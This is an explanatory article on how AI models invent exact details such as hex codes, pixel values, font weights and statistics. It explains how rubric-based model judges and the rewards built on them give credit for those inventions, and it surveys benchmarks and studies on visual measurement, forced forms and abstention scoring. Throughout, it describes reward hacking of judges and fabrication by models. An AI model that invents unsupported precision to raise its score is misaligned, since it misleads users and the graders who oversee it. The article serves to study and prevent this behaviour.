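# Fabricated precision in AI outputs: how invented measurements and details raise scores from judges, and how rubrics can stop it

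## What is fabricated precision, and how does it raise a score?

Fabricated precision is exact detail, such as a number, code or name, that an AI model states as fact when nothing available to it supports that exactness. It occurs in image descriptions, summaries and answers to research questions. It matters most when another model grades the answer, because a grader that rewards specific details but cannot check them will give points for invented ones.

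### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, two models review the same screenshot of a sign-up page. They have only the image, with no design file, measuring tool or stylesheet (the code that sets a web page's colours, sizes and fonts). Response A describes the button as mid-blue, the padding as generous and the typeface as a sans-serif, meaning letters without small strokes at their ends. Response B makes the same three points but gives the button colour as "#3B82F6", the padding as "24px" and the typeface as "Inter 600", though the model measured none of these.

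A pixel (px) is the unit designers use for distances on a screen, and padding is the empty space between an element's content and its edge, so "24px" rules out 23 and 25. A hex colour code has six digits in base sixteen, two each for the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. #3B82F6 therefore means red 59, green 130 and blue 246, which is one colour out of about 16.8 million, whereas "mid-blue" could describe a great many of them. Inter is a typeface, and 600 is its weight, the thickness of its strokes on a scale where 400 is regular and 700 is bold. Response B is far more specific than response A, but it is based on the same evidence.

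A judge now scores both with a ten-point rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached.

| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on colour, spacing and typeface | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Is clear and well organised | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives specific measurements or values | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Suggests an improvement | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The whole gap in scores comes from the third line. That criterion is presence-based, meaning that a response meets it by including a detail, whether or not the detail is correct. The scores are invented for this example. No published controlled study appears to have tested how judges score invented pixel values or colour codes, so the argument has to rely on related results.

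Researchers do give models this kind of task. In *UICrit*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini Pro Vision to critique 983 screens from mobile apps, and seven professional designers accepted only 776 of its 5,927 comments, or 13.1 per cent. That model is long out of date, and the designers judged whether each comment was valid, which is a broader question than whether its figures had any basis. In a more recent prompt, from *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026), a model gets a screenshot of a website and is asked for feedback on colour scheme, typography, button styling, spacing and margins, among other things. The model is not asked for measurements, but response B supplied them on these same subjects. In the critique task of *ScreenProof* (2026), a benchmark for finding design faults, the model also gets one screenshot and no target design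 to compare it with.

### Judges, rubrics and rewards

A judge is the person or model that scores a response. Here it is a model unless the text says otherwise. Developers use model judges because they are a scalable and cost-effective alternative to human evaluation, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). Some judges give a single overall mark, and others work through a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement, where they made unspoken standards of quality explicit. The paper distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which break quality down into minimal yes-or-no statements. The sign-up rubric is close to atomic, though "clear and well organised" would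 leave a judge some room for interpretation.

The same score can also train a model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, generated between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt in medicine and science. In one version of their method the judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all criteria:

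r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Response A would earn (4 + 3) / 10 = 0.7 and response B 0.9. The calculation treats measured and unmeasured values the same way. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 responses from the model in training, had a second model (GPT-4o-mini) score them, and updated the first model with GRPO, an algorithm that makes responses above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If A and B were in the same group, the update would favour B and reinforce the habit of attaching values.

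Dropping the rubric would not obviously help. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a comparison model on a direct rating from 1 to 10, with no criteria listed. With that kind of rating, whatever impressed the judge about "#3B82F6" would still affect the reward, but there would be no criterion scores to show where. With a rubric, a person can see why B got its two extra points, though no simple program can confirm that B deserved them. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of scoring, describes rubric-based rewards as "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable".

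A rubric can also include negative criteria, each naming a fault for which a response loses credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the reward by adding the weights of the desired properties present to the weights of the faults avoided, then dividing by the total weight. The sign-up rubric has no negative criterion, so response B loses no credit for inventing details.

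The score is only a proxy for the quality people want, however the designer builds it. Reward hacking means raising that score in training without the improvement it was meant to measure. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a linguistic form of it, in which a response satisfies the literal wording of a criterion but violates its intended meaning. They present this as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding. Response B fits the description well, since whoever wrote "gives specific measurements" presumably wanted a reviewer who had measured. Rubric-like criteria are also used outside laboratory experiments. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production models whose developers report using them in training or data preparation, often with only partial documentation.

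### Four kinds of specific detail

Work on automatic summaries supplies a starting point. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) divides hallucinations, meaning content that the source document does not bear out, into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material in the document, and extrinsic ones, which bring in material from outside it. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines the extrinsic sort as output that the source can neither support nor contradict. Scoring a response also requires a place for details that are sound and for honest approximations, which makes four kinds:

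- Supported by the input: "the button reads 'Create account'", where the label is legible in the screenshot.
- Contradicted by the input: "the form has five fields", where the screenshot shows three.
- Unverifiable from the input: "the typeface is Inter 600", where the judge can neither confirm nor refute it with the material that the task supplied.
- An estimate marked as an estimate: "the padding looks like 20 to 30 pixels, judging by eye".

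The form of a detail does not settle its kind. A hex code is perfectly respectable when somebody has measured it. The system in *From Visual Widgets to UI Code* (2026) runs text recognition and colour analysis on a screenshot before a model writes any code, and so obtains the position of each piece of text and up to eight dominant colours as hex codes, with the approximate share of pixels that each covers. Had such a tool returned #3B82F6, response B's code would count as supported. Had it returned a different blue for the button, the code would count as contradicted. With a bare screenshot and no tool, it is unverifiable at that degree of exactness. (How much a model can read from an image unaided is a separate matter.)

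Unverifiable details give a judge the most trouble. A judge that compares the response with the screenshot will catch the five fields but not "#3B82F6", because the code denotes a mid-blue and the button is mid-blue. The judge can check only this rough match, which thousands of neighbouring codes would also pass, yet the match makes the exact digits seem more credible. Some judges cannot check even the rough colour. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a training method for models that answer questions about images, the model that checks each criterion receives the response and the criterion but not the image. A judge has no more basis for marking the exact value false than for accepting it, but it can usefully check whether anything in the task's material supports a claim this exact.

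Even if the stylesheet later turns up and the padding is 24 pixels, Response B's figure was unsupported when the model wrote it. The model would have written "24px" just as readily if the designer had chosen 20, so the number carried no information about this page. A reader would still have had to measure the padding before relying on the number, which is the work it appeared to save. A judge that rewards the lucky guess also rewards guessing in general, which will produce wrong values on other pages.

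Precision is fabricated when nothing available to the model supports the detail, and reliable background knowledge counts as support. The 2022 *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* notes that material from outside the source is sometimes correct and can make a text more informative, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) makes the same point about facts drawn from external knowledge. A model that adds the year of a famous treaty to a summary may well be drawing on such knowledge. But general knowledge does not include the padding of one particular sign-up page, so it cannot support a figure for that. In practice, a reader cannot tell from the answer which details came from knowledge and which the model added out of habit.

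### Three neighbouring faults

An ordinary factual error is a claim that the evidence contradicts. The 2022 survey's example is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when its source gives 2019. Fabricated precision may be wrong, right or impossible to verify, so a search for errors will miss much of it. It also doesn't always come from a gap in understanding. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed GPT-5.5 a social-media post with a reply count but no visible replies. The model invented a public reaction in about 2 per cent of trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 trials when it filled in a data form with a compulsory field for sentiment.

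Response B is only about twenty characters longer than response A, too little for length bias, a judge's tendency to favor long answers, to explain a two-point difference. Length bias also seems to be weak in stronger judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless filler to answers and measured a bias of 0.547 for a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and roughly 0.13 for the more capable MiniMax models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a bias below 0.011 across a group of judges that included models released through April 2026, though under a single rubric for comparing pairs of answers. The two papers used different tests, so their figures can't be compared directly. Neither result bears on concreteness bias, a judge's tendency to prefer specific details, numbers and technical terms whether or not they are correct, because filler adds no claims.

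Finally, false precision starts from a real result and reports it with more digits than the method can justify. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in its catalogue of incidents with AI agents in the Earth sciences. An agent calculated a drought frequency of 0.30 events a year from three climate models with one run each, and printed it to three decimals. The value was the same under both emission scenarios, which was one of the signs that it was noise. Rounding the number and stating the sample size would largely fix that report. Rounding would not fix response B, because "about 25px" would have no more basis than "24px" when nothing was measured.

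### The same fault in text

Percentages can be fabricated as well as details about screens and colours. *FG-PRM* (2024), a paper on detecting faulty reasoning steps, includes the claim that 75 per cent of people prefer digital books to physical ones, and attributes it to a nonexistent 2023 study by a "Global Health Organization". The researchers wrote this claim themselves as an example in instructions for deliberately producing fabrications, so it shows what a fabricated statistic can look like, but not how often models produce them unasked.

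*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* gives an example in which a model's summary includes the year "2016", though the source document never mentions it. The reference summary, against which the model's summary was compared, contains the same unsupported year.

Kuznetsov and colleagues give an example under the heading "Fabricated precision". An agent answering a question about an inland city placed it "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline", although the data supplied to it didn't include that distance. The figure was roughly right, but it looked the same as the numbers in the output that did come from data. The word "approximately" did not make it an honest estimate, because three significant figures imply a calculation and the answer gave no basis for one. The researchers warn that their catalogue does not measure how often such cases occur.

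*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) provides one count of fabrication by a travel-booking agent in actual use. It examined 1,275 turns in which the agent had search results and printed a table of flights. In 1,245 of them every row came from the results, and in 25 the agent garbled or recombined real entries. In the remaining five, about 0.4 per cent, the system had never delivered the table the user asked about, and the agent invented two-row tables with flight numbers such as UA123 and JL789.

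## Which visual details can a model read from an image?

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can usually read the words in a screenshot, name its main colours and describe its layout. It is much less reliable about exact distances, colour codes and font properties. Some of that detail was never in the image, and some is lost when software prepares the image for the model.

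### From screenshot to tokens

The model works from the image it receives rather than opening the screenshot as a file and measuring it, and software first shrinks any image that exceeds a size limit. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude models with the standard limit receive a 1920×1080 screenshot at 1456×819 pixels, about 76 per cent of its original width. A 24-pixel gap then spans about 18 pixels. A line one pixel wide would be narrower than a pixel at the new size, so the resizing blends it with whatever lies beside it. The edges of letters and buttons blend in the same way, while large flat areas of colour stay more or less unchanged.

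Newer models lose less detail at this stage. Anthropic sets a higher limit for Claude 4.7 and later models, and a 1920×1080 screenshot fits within it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra receives an image at its original dimensions by default, unless one side exceeds 65,535 pixels. Developers can choose a lower level of detail, and the lowest shrinks the image to fit within 512×512 pixels.

The software then divides the image into a grid of square patches, 28 pixels wide for Claude and 32 for GPT-6 Astra. A 28-pixel patch contains 784 pixels with three colour values each, or 2,352 numbers. A 24-pixel gap is narrower than one patch and may straddle two.

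In the usual design, a neural network called a vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what the patches contain. A projection layer then converts these vectors into visual tokens, the form that the language model takes as input. The language model writes its answer from these tokens and the text of the question. Modern Descartes' *Multimodal LLMs are blind* (2025), an essay about slightly older models, compares this to working from a screen reader's caption of about 250 words. The essay calls the analogy imprecise because no caption exists, but the language model likewise cannot use a detail that is missing from the encoding.

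It is hard to tell how much detail the encoding loses. In *HueManity*, Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) tested nine vision-language models on two-digit numbers hidden in patterns of coloured dots, like those in a test for colour blindness. People read 99.4 per cent of the numbers, and a small image classifier trained on 2,000 examples read 96.5 per cent. The best of the nine models, GPT-4.1, read 33.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that patches disrupt fine detail and that the projection layer acts as a bottleneck. Their results show that the images contained enough information, but not which step lost it. All nine models date from early 2025 or before.

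### Pixel measurements

The pixels in a screenshot are often not the pixels that a designer specifies. Designers write stylesheets in a language called CSS, and a CSS pixel is a unit of layout. A high-density display uses several physical pixels to draw each CSS pixel. At double density there are two in each direction, so a gap that measures 48 pixels in the screenshot is 24 CSS pixels:

CSS pixels = screenshot pixels / scale factor = 48 / 2 = 24

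If that screenshot is 1920 pixels wide and the software shrinks it to 1456, the gap is only about 36 pixels wide in the image the model processes. To recover the stylesheet's value of 24 pixels, the model would need both the resizing ratio and the display's scale factor: 36.4 × (1920 / 1456) / 2 = 24.

A screenshot rarely shows its scale factor. The image's dimensions sometimes reveal it, as with a phone that always produces screenshots of one size, but the dimensions of a cropped web page don't. File names and metadata might record the scale, but OpenAI warns that its models don't process either. Even a perfect measurement would not always reveal the value in the stylesheet, because 24 pixels of padding looks exactly like 16 pixels of padding plus 8 of margin (the space outside an element) if both have the same background.

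*We Benchmarked 10 Vision Models on Clicking What They See* (Kwasniewski, 2026) tested ten models on one screenshot of a phone and one of a web dashboard. Every model answered all the questions about what was visible. When asked for the coordinates of eight targets, three models hit all eight, five hit between one and seven, and two hit none. In five further runs, the three models that hit all eight clicked an average of 16 pixels (GPT-5.6 Luna), 59 pixels (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 128 pixels (Claude Sonnet 5) from the centre of the target.

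Those distances somewhat overstate the models' errors, since the task was to click inside the target, not at its centre. But measuring a gap means locating two edges, and a 16-pixel error at either one is a third of the 48-pixel gap. The test is also very small and comes from a company that sells automated software testing, but it dates from August 2026 and covers recent models.

Part of the difficulty is expressing a position as a number. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models Is a Readout Limit*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, 200 photographs and asked it which of nine grid cells contained a named object in each. The model was right 68.5 per cent of the time when the options were English phrases such as "top-left", but 20.0 per cent when they were pixel coordinates for the same cells. Guessing would give 11.1 per cent. Accuracy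 recovered to 59.5 per cent with coordinates on a fixed scale from 0 to 999, similar to the system that the model's developers describe using for locations.

So the model could locate the object roughly but could not convert that location into pixel coordinates. A Gemini model lost 11.1 points on photographs when the options were coordinates, but GPT-4o showed no such loss. In models with this problem, "near the top left" can be well supported by what they extracted from the image, while pixel coordinates for the same object are close to a guess.

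Models face a different task when the image includes a scale, as a picture of a ruler or pressure gauge does. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) introduces MeasureBench, a benchmark for reading measurements from images. A sign-up page has no such scale, so a model that reads instruments well would still lack the scale factor.

### Colour codes

Most current models name colours well. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes FontBench, a test using 250 generated images of text. For each image, 15 models answered four multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about the text's font family, size, style and colour. Thirteen models chose the right colour at least 89 per cent of the time, and the other two did no better than guessing. In a separate check on three of the models, colour accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even when the researchers blurred or heavily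 compressed the images.

That result supports "mid-blue" but not "#3B82F6". The code #3C83F5 differs from #3B82F6 by one unit in each of red, green and blue, and nobody could see the difference on a normal screen. A model has to get all three values exactly right to give the correct code.

The file format can also alter the colour values. PNG, the usual format for screenshots, preserves every pixel. JPEG saves space by discarding fine variation, and it usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, so the values in a blue button may shift by a few units, especially around its label. Even a tool that reads the pixels perfectly will then return a colour code that isn't in the stylesheet.

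Transparency causes a larger discrepancy. When an element is partly transparent, the browser mixes its colour with the background:

displayed colour = α × element colour + (1 − α) × background colour

If a designer sets a button to #3B82F6 at 80 per cent opacity on a white page, the red value on screen is 0.8 × 59 + 0.2 × 255, or about 98. The same calculation gives 155 for green and 248 for blue, so the button appears as #629BF8. A solid #629BF8 button would look identical. The screenshot contains only the blended colour, so nobody can work out the original colour code from the button alone.

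Encoders may also group shades differently from people. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) took 500 shades around each reference colour, 250 of them too close to it for people to distinguish. They measured the overlap between those 250 and the 250 that an encoder placed nearest to the reference. The best of 50 encoders scored about 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match, and blues generally scored worse than other hues. These figures are hard to interpret because, under the procedure as described, picking 250 shades at random would score about 0.33. A mismatch with human vision also would not prove that an encoder cannot separate two shades.

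*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a task closer to giving a colour code. Models saw an image of a single colour and picked its code from a short list. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 49.0 per cent of the time and the larger Cambrian-34B 57.3 per cent. The researchers gave people the other tasks in the benchmark but left this one out, reasoning that people are not attuned to exact differences between codes. Both models are old now, and newer ones may well do better.

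Frontera Del Valle also found that a model identified colours much better with words than with numbers. Qwen3-VL-4B identified the colour of a square in 84.4 per cent of trials when the options were words, but in 21.8 per cent when they were hue angles, which give a colour's position on a colour wheel. Guessing would score 16.7 per cent. When each angle appeared next to the wrong colour word, the model followed the word in 75.1 per cent of trials and the angle in 5.1 per cent. The result may not apply to hex codes, which are common on the web, while hue angles are rarely used. None of these studies had a current model write a hex code without a list of options, which is what response B did in the sign-up example.

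### Typefaces, weights and sizes

Similar typefaces differ in small details. Arial and Helvetica have nearly the same proportions and differ most clearly in the ends of strokes and in a few letters such as "G" and "R". In ordinary 16-pixel text, these details can be smaller than a pixel, and shrinking the image blurs them further. The difference in stroke thickness between weights 500 and 600 is also a fraction of a pixel at that size. Operating systems smooth text differently, so the same weight can look heavier on one computer than on another.

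The font size in a stylesheet doesn't give the height of the letters, because each typeface fills its allotted space differently. Lower-case letters in Verdana at 16 pixels are about as tall as those in Times New Roman at 19. A model therefore needs to know both the typeface and the display's scale factor before it can convert a letter's height into a font size. The screenshot may also show a different typeface from the one named in the stylesheet, since the browser substitutes another if a font such as Inter fails to load.

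In FontBench, Zhou and colleagues included typefaces, sizes and styles that are easy to tell apart as well as some that are hard. The three models with the highest overall scores did as follows, in per cent correct:

| Model (tested by March 2026) | Family | Size | Style | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8 | 52.4 | 33.6 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.0 | 44.8 | 28.0 | 97.6 |
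| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 99.6 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

When asked whether text was regular, bold, italic or bold italic, the models mostly answered "regular", whatever the image showed. People can usually tell these font styles apart at a glance. A claim such as "Inter 600" requires a finer distinction, between two weights that are both somewhat bold.

A list of four options also makes the task easier than it would be in a design review. *Texture or Semantics?* (2025) tests models on 15 common typefaces. When Zhou and colleagues ran newer models on this benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash got 40.5 per cent right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 22.9 and GPT-5.2 got 20.8, compared with 6.7 for guessing. In some of the benchmark's images, the text spells the name of a different font. On those images every Qwen model fell to the level of guessing, apparently because the models reported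 the name they read instead of the typeface. The words in a screenshot can therefore affect what a model claims about its typography.

Resizing an image also affects how well a model can read font size. At a quarter of the original resolution, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did no better than guessing. GPT-5.2 also did no better than guessing at double resolution, where the letters were larger and no detail was missing. This suggests that GPT-5.2 is calibrated to the scale of its training images, which would be a serious weakness with screenshots from displays of different pixel densities.

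Training can fix some of this. After Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 synthetic examples, its score on font size rose from 44.4 to 66.4 per cent, higher than every commercial model in the test. They trained only a small set of added parameters, so they conclude that the encoder had already captured the relevant features and the model had never learned to report them. Accuracy on font style barely changed. They attribute this to the encoder's design, since boldness is relative to a typeface's normal thickness, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations.

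### DiffSpot: one changed property

Most of these tests use artificial images or photographs, but *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) uses web pages and covers spacing, colour and typography together. The researchers changed one CSS property of one element in a page's code, so they knew exactly what the change was, and took screenshots before and after at 1280×800 pixels. They kept a pair only if the pixels changed inside that element and nowhere else.

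The benchmark has 3,900 such pairs, spread evenly over 13 properties and three levels of difficulty, and another 500 pairs with no difference. The researchers showed each pair to 13 models and asked them to list the differences. Another model compared the answers with the record of the change and accepted loose descriptions, such as "thicker text" for a change in font weight from 400 to 700. In a sample of 477 of these verdicts, a majority of three human reviewers agreed with 97.1 per cent.

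| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All changes | False reports on identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5 | 38.9 | 22.7 | 40.7 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2 | 36.4 | 18.6 | 36.4 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2 | 30.5 | 21.8 | 31.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8 | 30.5 | 12.2 | 30.5 | 0.4 |

The hard changes are small, such as a single step on a standard scale of colours or corner sizes. How often models noticed a change depended heavily on the type of property. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0 per cent of the changes in how a row of content is distributed across the page, which move whole blocks. No model found more than 26.7 per cent of the changed colour gradients. The median model found 4.0 per cent of the changes to line height, the vertical space each line of text occupies, and 13.3 per cent of the changes to rounded corners. The number of pixels that changed was almost uncorrelated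 with how often models noticed.

DiffSpot is harder than a design review in one way and easier in two. A model has to search the whole page for one change, so it may miss a difference that it could have seen if someone had pointed to the element. But it has a second image for comparison and does not have to give any values. A reviewer who writes "line height 1.5" from one screenshot is giving an exact value without a second image to compare. If models usually fail to notice that line height has changed, their figures for it from a single screenshot deserve little trust.

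The scores also become outdated quickly. The test has no results for GPT-6 Astra, which receives larger images without resizing. However, resizing was probably not the main problem for the models in the table at 1280×800. Better models should estimate more accurately, but they still can't recover a scale factor or opacity setting that the image doesn't contain.

### When exact values are legitimate

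An exact value is legitimate when the model had a source for it, such as the stylesheet, the design file or a tool that samples pixels from the image. Each kind of source supports different claims:

| What the model had | What it can state exactly | What it can only estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A screenshot | Legible text, including any measurements printed in the image | Distances, colour codes, and the family, weight and size of a font |
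| A screenshot and a pixel-sampling tool | Distances in screenshot pixels, and the colours of sampled pixels | The font, and the CSS values behind the distances and colours |
| The stylesheet | The values written in it | How the page looks if other rules override them or a font fails to load |
| The design file | The values that the designer specified | Whether the finished page matches them |

If a model knows the scale factor, it can convert the 48 pixels measured by a pixel-sampling tool into 24 CSS pixels. The tool measures colour as displayed, which can differ from the colour set in the stylesheet. For the partly transparent button, it would return #629BF8, so a model could correctly report that the button appears as #629BF8 on screen. That measurement wouldn't support a claim that the stylesheet sets the button to #629BF8, and in this case the claim would be wrong.

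## Why do models invent details that the input does not supply?

A model given only a screenshot could report the width of a gap as unknown or give a rough range. Three causes make it more likely to invent a value: a request that leaves no place for "unknown", grading that gives no credit for abstaining, and a learned habit of repeating values that are common in the training data. These causes often act together, but researchers have studied them separately, with different kinds of evidence.

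### A form with no room for "unknown"

Usman designed PhantomFill so that only the answer format changes. Its main set has 40 social-media posts with no visible replies, like the one described earlier, so any definite answer about how people reacted is invented.

Each model answers the same question in three formats, which Usman calls rungs:

- Prose: two to four sentences, in which the model is free to say that it has no evidence.
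- A form with a way out: a set of fields in JSON, a text format that other software can read, where every field accepts either "insufficient_evidence" or an empty value.
- A compulsory form: a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation, with no option for missing evidence.

The coerced fabrication rate is the share of answers on the compulsory form that give definite values for things the input doesn't show. The escape utilisation rate is the share of answers that use the escape option on the form that has one, and equals 100 per cent minus that form's fabrication rate. A simple program can score both forms, but prose answers need a judge. A second judge from a different model family agreed with the first on 93 per cent of answers.

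The table shows the percentage of answers with an invented reaction, and its last column gives the escape utilisation rate. Each figure is based on 40 trials, except those for Opus 4.8, which had 53 trials on each form.

| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Compulsory form | Escape utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
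| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case, because it stopped inventing details completely when each field in the form had one added value that it could enter instead.

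The other results are more mixed than the column of hundreds suggests. The first nine models in the table are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and six of these already invented a reaction in at least 92 per cent of their prose answers, so the form could raise their rates only slightly. Usman concludes that all nine ignore the way out, which is too strong for Gemma 4 26B, whose rate fell to 60 per cent when it had one. Haiku 4.5 changed in the opposite direction from GPT-5.5. It invented reactions in over half of its prose answers, but refused to fill in the compulsory form in all 40 trials and explained why.

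The open-weight models may have failed to detect that they could decline. Usman tested five of them with software that blocks any output that doesn't fit the form but allows "insufficient_evidence" or an empty value. None of the five used either option for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation in any of its 40 trials, but together they did so 12 times for a field on how controversial the post was. A typical answer reported a positive mood, listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody wrote, and then reported insufficient evidence about the controversy.

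Usman takes this to mean that the models don't use the opt-out when it would leave them without an answer. The pattern may have a more ordinary explanation, such as "controversy level" being a less familiar label than "sentiment", and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

Telling a model not to guess also had less effect on invention than the form did. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut invention in prose from 39 to 4 per cent. On the compulsory form, it made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, though it reduced Phi-4's rate from 100 per cent to zero. This part of the study had only ten trials per model.

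A second set of items consists of 20 customer-support tickets for phone calls that nobody transcribed. On the compulsory form, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 cases, usually inferring frustration from details such as a high priority and repeated contacts. The sentiment field accepted only words from a list, so the model could not write that the sentiment was unknown. GPT-5.5 invented complaints in 3 cases. It invented no quotations, because the quotation field accepted any text and the model wrote that no quote was available. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

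A design-review form with a required number field for padding would put a model in the same position. The model could enter "24" but not "roughly 20 to 30", which a text field would allow. Usman expects the effect in any field for which the input lacks evidence, but has tested only reactions to posts and support tickets, all synthetic and in English.

Refusal can also cause problems, because software that expects a completed form may crash when it receives a paragraph of explanation. On the support tickets, Opus 4.8 avoided this by returning valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman suggests training models to do this when they cannot fill in a field honestly.

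Forms can't explain every invented detail. The reviewer in the sign-up example was writing prose and could have left out the hex code, as response A did.

### Marking that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Guessing on an exam question can earn a student marks that leaving it blank cannot. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues applied this reasoning to language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and *Nature* published a revised version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

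Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining always scores 0, so guessing never lowers the expected score, and raises it whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model optimized only for its score should answer every question.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Choose a confidence threshold t, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points while abstaining still scores 0. The expected score of a guess becomes:

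p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 3 = −1.00 | Abstain |

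The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula and the journal version both give 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would be worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

An examiner can create the same incentive without deducting marks for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining 0.75, answering again raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75 per cent.

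Most tests of language models have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a model judge score answers from 1 to 10. The instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer that an honest "I don't know" could score below an answer with invented content, but they did not measure how judges apply the instructions.

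Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect on rankings. The older o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, despite making more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

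The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. The share of questions GPT-5-mini declined to answer fell from 63.2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 per cent, and its errors rose to 76.7 per cent. The stated marking rule changed how often the model guessed, even though its knowledge stayed the same.

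They also tried a simple way of reducing errors on four larger models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 per cent, but its average score, with one point deducted per error, rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer comparing versions by accuracy would have rejected a change that made all four more reliable.

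These experiments show that accuracy scores favour guessing and that models change their behaviour when told the scoring rules. They don't show how much of today's fabrication comes from past scoring, because none of them compared versions of the same model trained under different scoring schemes.

The argument also assumes that the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model assigns a 20 per cent chance to the padding being exactly 24 pixels. With t = 0.75 and a judge that has the stylesheet, writing "24px" has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so the model should leave it out. A judge that has only the screenshot and accepts any plausible value would award 1 point every time, regardless of the model's confidence. If a judge catches only some inventions, the penalty must be larger to deter them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they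 note that model graders may sometimes mark incorrect bluffs as correct.

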